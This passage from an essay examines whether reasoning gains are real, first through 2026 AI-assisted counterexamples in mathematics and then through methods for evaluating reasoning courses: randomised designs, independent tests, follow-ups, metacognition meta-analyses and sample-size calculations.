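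Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, report that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt and people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation. They trace most of the ingredients to earlier work in number theory. One new ingredient was letting the complexity of the number systems grow without limit. They also say that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture, so a model that repeated expert opinion would have tried to prove it.

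People disagree about how original this was. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts thought a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, and that OpenAI's own Sébastien Bubeck said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Arul Shankar, one of the nine, credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". This disagreement matters less than it might seem for whether the gain is real, because the target is to reason well about unfamiliar problems. Applying known tools from number theory to a question about points in a plane is a good example of that, and it is far transfer by any ordinary standard.

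OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so this was a selected success. Selection makes a high test score look better than it is, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. It does hide the failure rate. A model that solves one famous problem may fail at most others, and may be just as confident when it fails. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, without special training for mathematics, but didn't specify in the announcement which part of its training led to the proof, so the result can't be attributed to any particular method.

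*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes something like a second test of the same problem. A system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on it for 15 rounds, carrying partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. It produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The researchers had switched off its internet access, but OpenAI's solution already existed by then, so the test depends on that solution being absent from the model's training data, which can't be guaranteed once a problem has been solved.

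The second conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The Jacobian conjecture said that it then never sends *any* two points to the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with its model Claude Fable:

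$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can confirm by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the example with Isabelle, a program that checks each logical step.

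Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a determinant of this kind could have more than 1,300 coefficients that must all be zero, far more than the map has coefficients to adjust. A blind search would therefore have been very unlikely to succeed. The conjecture is still open for maps with two variables.

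It is less clear here how much of the thinking the model did. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The example is correct regardless of who found it, but it is weaker evidence about a model's reasoning than a proof that a model wrote in one attempt.

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports an exchange with Claude a day or so after a counterexample to the conjecture was announced. Asked whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, Claude replied that the question rested on a mistake, because nobody had found a counterexample. That reply agreed with everything published until that week, so asking again and checking for inconsistent answers would probably not have exposed the error.

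## How to check whether a gain is real

A trainer can't compare a student with an untrained copy, as researchers can with a language model, so the trainer has to rule out other explanations for a higher score one at a time. Suppose a college plans a ten-week evening course in weighing evidence and has written a 40-question test for it. The college could take the following steps, most of which it has to plan before the first lesson.

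### Eight steps in order

1. Write down the target and how much each measure of it should rise. The college might expect 0.4 SD on its own test, 0.2 SD on someone else's test of reasoning, and nothing on a spelling test. This stops it from choosing its favourite outcome after seeing the results. If a useless course is scored on ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The spelling test has another purpose. If spelling scores rise too, the trained group may simply be trying harder.
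2. List the other ways the score could rise. Students might remember questions, pick up how the examiners word a wrong answer, or spend longer on the second sitting. The weakest might drop out, so the college should test everyone it assigned to the course, including people who stopped coming. A colleague who doubts the course will probably write a better list than the person who designed it.
3. Keep the instructions, rewards, time limits and rating scales the same at every sitting. Otherwise people may answer differently without thinking differently, as some laboratory volunteers probably did once their confidence ratings earned money. If a person marks the answers, she should mark both batches together, without names or dates.
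4. Assign people at random to this course or to another one that they also expect to help. A class in public speaking might do, and the college can ask both groups at the start how much they expect their reasoning to improve. The comparison removes practice effects, regression to the mean and most of the effect of expectation.
5. Use questions that nobody has seen, in two versions, and give half of each group version A first and the other half version B. New questions rule out remembered answers, and swapping the versions prevents an easier second test from looking like progress.
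6. Add a test made by someone with no stake in the course, and don't show it to the teachers. This catches gains that depend on the course's own wording, examples and idea of a good answer.
7. Measure once without announcing it. A month later, the college could ask all its evening students to comment on a proposal to change the library's opening hours, and count how many ask for missing evidence. This catches skills that people use only when they know someone is testing them. Students should agree at enrolment that researchers may study some of their later work.
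8. Measure again after a delay of several months. This catches gains that fade once the lessons stop.

Researchers often skip the follow-up test. *Are metacognition interventions in young children effective?* (Eberhart, Schäfer and Bryce, 2025) pooled 67 studies of programmes for children of preschool and primary-school age. Only 19 had usable follow-up results, from an average of 15 weeks after the first test. Straight after the programmes, the trained children's metacognition was 0.62 SD better than the comparison children's. At follow-up it was 0.12 SD better, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the studies behind the first figure had no follow-up, so the drop doesn't show how much any group of children lost. The measured benefit for language skills fell less, from 0.63 SD to 0.45 SD.

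In the same studies, the choice of test mattered a great deal, but it made no significant difference whether the comparison group was active or passive, or whether researchers assigned children at random. The lack of a difference counts slightly against step 4, although comparisons between such varied studies can easily miss one.

### Tests made by the researchers and by others

On tests of school subjects that the researchers had written themselves, the average benefit was 0.88 SD. On standardised tests it was 0.12 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.22. The figures for language tests alone were almost the same, at 0.93 and 0.13. Eberhart and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and studies that use standardised tests may differ in other ways, such as being larger, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

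The gap is usually smaller in research on other kinds of teaching. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin, whose review EdCentral summarises, compared 1,553 results from 373 studies of programmes in reading, science, maths and behaviour. They found larger effects on tests made by people with a stake in the programme, and study quality did not explain the difference. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* analysed answers to individual questions in 30 studies and estimated the gap at 0.24 SD.

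There are two different reasons to expect a larger gain on a researcher's own test than on a standardised one. A researcher who teaches children to plan essays will naturally test essay planning, which a standardised language test may hardly cover. In that case, the researcher's test is the fairer one. But her test may also share its format and examples with the lessons, so that children recognise what she wants.

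Results for individual questions can help tell these apart. Suppose the college's students gain four questions out of 40 on average. That could come from a rise of 10 percentage points on every question, which is roughly what better reasoning would produce. It could also come from a rise of 50 points on eight questions and none on the other 32, in which case the college should look at what those eight have in common with its lessons. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences* reports that effects tended to be larger where the benefit varied more from question to question. Allowing for this variation, and for how the benefit was related to the questions' easiness, reduced the gap between the two kinds of test from 0.24 to 0.15 SD, which leaves more than half of it unexplained.

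It also matters who runs the study. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) found larger effect sizes in studies commissioned by developers than in independent studies (*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*). This can happen without cheating, because a developer can choose which outcome to measure, which schools to include and when to stop, and may not publish a disappointing result.

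### Eight months of extra progress

The Education Endowment Foundation is an English charity that funds trials of teaching methods. Its advice page for schools, *Metacognition and self-regulation*, estimates that teaching pupils to plan, monitor and evaluate their work adds eight months' progress over a year, at very low cost. The estimate is based on 355 studies. The charity raised it from seven months in May 2025 after adding 107 new studies, as it announced in *EEF launches comprehensive updates to ten strands*.

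The charity's review *Metacognition and Self-Regulated Learning* (2025) reports very large average benefits, from 0.68 standard deviations for reading strategies to 0.86 for memory strategies. These figures are close to what Eberhart and colleagues found on researcher-made tests, and five to seven times what they found on standardised ones. The charity lowered its rating of the evidence because many studies had no independent evaluation, and it warns that evaluators connected with a programme typically report larger effects.

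The charity has also paid for independent trials. One programme, ReflectED, teaches primary pupils to set goals, assess their progress and record reflections on their learning. In *ReflectED Metacognition*, the charity described the results of a first trial as mixed but promising. It then paid for a much larger trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 112 schools either to the programme or to carry on as usual. The main outcomes were national tests in maths and reading. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Independent evaluation of ReflectED*, gives the earlier maths result and the reason to expect a benefit in reading.

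In Philosophy for Children, pupils discuss philosophical questions together. The charity links the programme to both metacognition and character education. Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2015), in *Philosophy for Children*, found small benefits in a first trial, and here too a larger trial followed.

| Trial | Effect on reading (SD) | Effect on maths (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| ReflectED, first | −0.15 | 0.30 |
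| ReflectED, second | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Philosophy for Children, first | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Philosophy for Children, second | No evidence of an effect | No evidence of an effect |

We should expect the effect to shrink somewhat in the second trial, because the charity repeats trials that went well, and some of those were lucky. The first ReflectED result in maths had an interval from −0.04 to 0.63, so it was never strong evidence. *ReflectED* (Gascoine, Tracey and colleagues, 2022) reports a much narrower interval for maths in the second trial, from −0.18 to 0.09, or between two months less progress and one month more in the charity's units. Pupils' self-ratings of metacognition didn't improve either, though such questionnaires are weak evidence either way.

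Teachers had a better impression of both programmes. Staff in ReflectED schools felt that pupils had become more aware of their own learning. The Education Endowment Foundation reports that 93% of teachers in the second trial of Philosophy for Children thought pupils had got better at expressing their views clearly, but pupils' own answers about explaining their ideas showed no significant benefit. The teachers may have noticed something that a single survey question didn't measure. But they had spent two years on the programme, and most had no comparison class to watch.

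Defenders of metacognition teaching can reply that some comparison schools in the ReflectED trial were already teaching metacognition, which would hide part of any benefit. Also, in more than half of the ReflectED schools, pupils did not complete the planned two online reflections a week, though many also reflected aloud or on paper. The charity now advises teaching these strategies within ordinary subjects rather than in separate thinking-skills lessons, whereas ReflectED had its own weekly half-hour. So the trial is evidence about one programme as schools used it, and a better one might do more.

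Near-zero results are also common across all kinds of trials run by the charity. *Review of EEF Projects* (Demack, Maxwell and colleagues, 2021) combined 82 of them and found an average effect of 0.04 SD. Most of the outcomes were commercial tests or official results, not tests written by the developers. ReflectED therefore did about as well as a typical programme tested this way, which is some defence of it but makes an average of eight months even harder to believe.

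For a primary school that adopts such a programme, the 0.12 SD from standardised tests seems a much better guide. The charity counted effects of about that size as two months' progress in the first trial of Philosophy for Children. Gascoine and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fit the charity's guidance, but still consider the wider evidence for metacognition extensive. Much of that evidence has the same weakness, so more studies of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

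### The evening course in numbers

Suppose the college follows the procedure with 200 people, 100 in each group. On the college's own test, the trained group gains 0.60 SD and the comparison group gains 0.20, a difference of 0.40. On the independent test, the trained group gains only 0.10 SD more than the comparison group.

To see how far chance could have moved these figures, the college needs the standard error, the typical error in a difference between two groups. With scores in SD units it is

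$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}} \approx 0.14$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

| Test | Advantage of the trained group (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The college's own | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.68 |
| Independent | 0.10 | −0.18 to 0.38 |

The course almost certainly raised scores on the college's own test. The result on the independent test is consistent with a course that does slight harm, has no effect, or is well worth ten evenings. It would therefore be wrong for an opponent to announce that the gain vanished on the independent test, or for the college to advertise that a quarter of it carried over.

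The whole gain could still be real. Suppose the college's test has a loading of 0.8 on reasoning ability and the independent test has a loading of 0.6. If the course improved ability by 0.5 SD, scores should rise by 0.40 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second. The interval for the independent test includes 0.30, but it also includes zero, the rise we would expect if the course had only taught students to do well on the college's test.

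A larger trial would help. To have an 80% chance of a significant result if the true benefit is 0.10 SD, the number of people in each group has to be about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

where 1.96 is for the 95% interval and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Halving the benefit would quadruple the number. Few colleges have 3,140 evening students to spare, but there is a cheaper way to gain precision. If the college gives the independent test before the course as well, and adjusts for those scores, it removes much of the variation between people. In the second ReflectED trial, pupils' earlier and later maths scores correlated at 0.70. With a correlation that high, the college would need only 51% as many people (1 − 0.70²), or about 800 per group. With its original 200, the interval would narrow to between −0.10 and 0.30.

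Assigning whole schools or classes makes a trial's result less precise, because pupils in the same school tend to have similar scores. The ReflectED trial analysed more than 4,000 pupils, but its schools differed so much that its result was only about as precise as if 600 pupils had been assigned individually. Large trials often have this problem. Those covered by *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) had confidence intervals averaging 0.30 SD wide, which is too wide to distinguish a useful programme from a useless one when most effects are small.

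The college's results suggest that the course teaches people to do better on questions like its own. We don't yet know whether they reason better elsewhere. If the course is cheap and people enjoy it, that may be reason enough to continue while collecting more data, but it would not justify making the course compulsory.

### One person practising alone

A person who trains alone can randomly assign problems, rather than people, to groups. She asks a friend to collect 40 problems of the kind she wants to improve at, from sources she doesn't use for practice, and seal each in an envelope. The friend shuffles the envelopes and deals them into two piles of 20. The trainee works through one pile, trains for three months, and then works through the other with the same time limit. Someone then marks all 40 answers in mixed order without knowing which pile each came from.

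Sealing the problems keeps her from practising on them, and shuffling them makes it unlikely that one pile is much easier than the other. Blind marking matters most when the answers are arguments or plans, because a friend who marks them hoping to see progress will tend to find it. She should also fix the date of the second test in advance, because if she waits until she feels sharp, she will compare an ordinary day with a good one.

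Suppose she solves 10 problems out of 20 before the training and 13 out of 20 afterwards. A rise from 50% to 65% looks encouraging, but its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{20}+\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20}} \approx 0.155$$

or about 15 percentage points, the same size as the improvement itself. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 45. The shuffle gives a more direct way to see this. She solved 23 of the 40 problems. If the training had done nothing and she would have solved the same 23 whenever she met them, the shuffle alone would have put 13 or more of them in the second pile about one time in four.

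To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%, she would need about 170 problems in each pile. That is possible with quick estimation questions but impractical with problems that take an evening each. Marking each answer out of ten gives more information than marking it right or wrong, if the marker can award partial credit consistently. She could also pool her results with other people's. If 20 people each do 20 problems before and 20 after, the standard error of their average improvement falls to about 3.5 points, and a 15-point rise would be very unlikely to come from chance.

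Even with more problems, she can't tell whether the training caused the improvement. In those three months she may also have changed jobs, started sleeping better or read a good book on statistics. She can choose two skills that she hasn't practised, such as estimating quantities and finding flaws in arguments, toss a coin to decide which to train, and test both before and after. Better sleep should improve both skills, while the training should mainly improve the one she practised. This comparison is noisier, because the difference between two changes has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as that of either change alone. Her expectations can also still affect the results, since she knows which skill she trained.

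Someone testing a habit that works at once and wears off quickly can randomise days. She flips a coin each morning to decide whether to write down an alternative explanation before every judgement that day, then compares the two kinds of day after a few months. This design suits checklists and reminders. It is a poor test of anything she learns permanently, because the learning would also help on days without the exercise and so reduce the measured difference.

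### When the checks mislead

A good course can show no detectable gain on an independent test because the test is too broad. Suppose a course in reading medical statistics covers a tenth of a general reasoning test and raises success on those questions from 50% to 70%. The total score rises by two percentage points. If people's scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points, that is a gain of 0.13 SD, which a trial with 200 people would probably fail to detect.

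Wolf and Harbatkin's review separates independent tests into broad and narrow ones, as EdCentral explains. A trainer can use both by asking an outsider to write new questions on exactly what the course taught and adding a general test. If scores rise only on the narrow test, people learned the material but didn't carry it over to other problems. That result is a success for a course in medical statistics but a failure for one that promised better judgement in general, so the trainer should write down beforehand which of the two she is offering.

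Outcomes outside the classroom, such as grades, earnings or avoided mistakes, are closer to what people want from better thinking, but many other things affect them, so a real benefit is hard to detect. If a course improves reasoning by 0.3 SD, and each SD of reasoning raises income by 0.2 SD, income should rise by 0.06 SD. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 4,400 people in each group, followed for years. We therefore learn almost nothing about the course from a small trial that finds no effect on income. A large effect in a small trial is also suspect, because a true effect of 0.06 SD could reach significance there only if chance inflated the estimate.

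All eight steps also depend on nobody gaining much by passing the checks. If the college began to pay its teachers according to results on the independent test, they would learn its format within a year or two and prepare students for it. The unannounced library exercise would probably work only once, because students would tell each other about it.

Keeping the stakes low helps, but a check is hardly worth running if it can never change a decision. The Education Endowment Foundation has no plans for another trial of Philosophy for Children because the last one found no benefit to attainment. That is a sensible use of the result, but it gives the developers of the next programme a reason to prepare pupils for the evaluators' test. A partial remedy is to name five suitable tests before the course starts and pick one at random after the last lesson. Teachers could still prepare pupils for all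 five, but that would mean teaching much of the subject.
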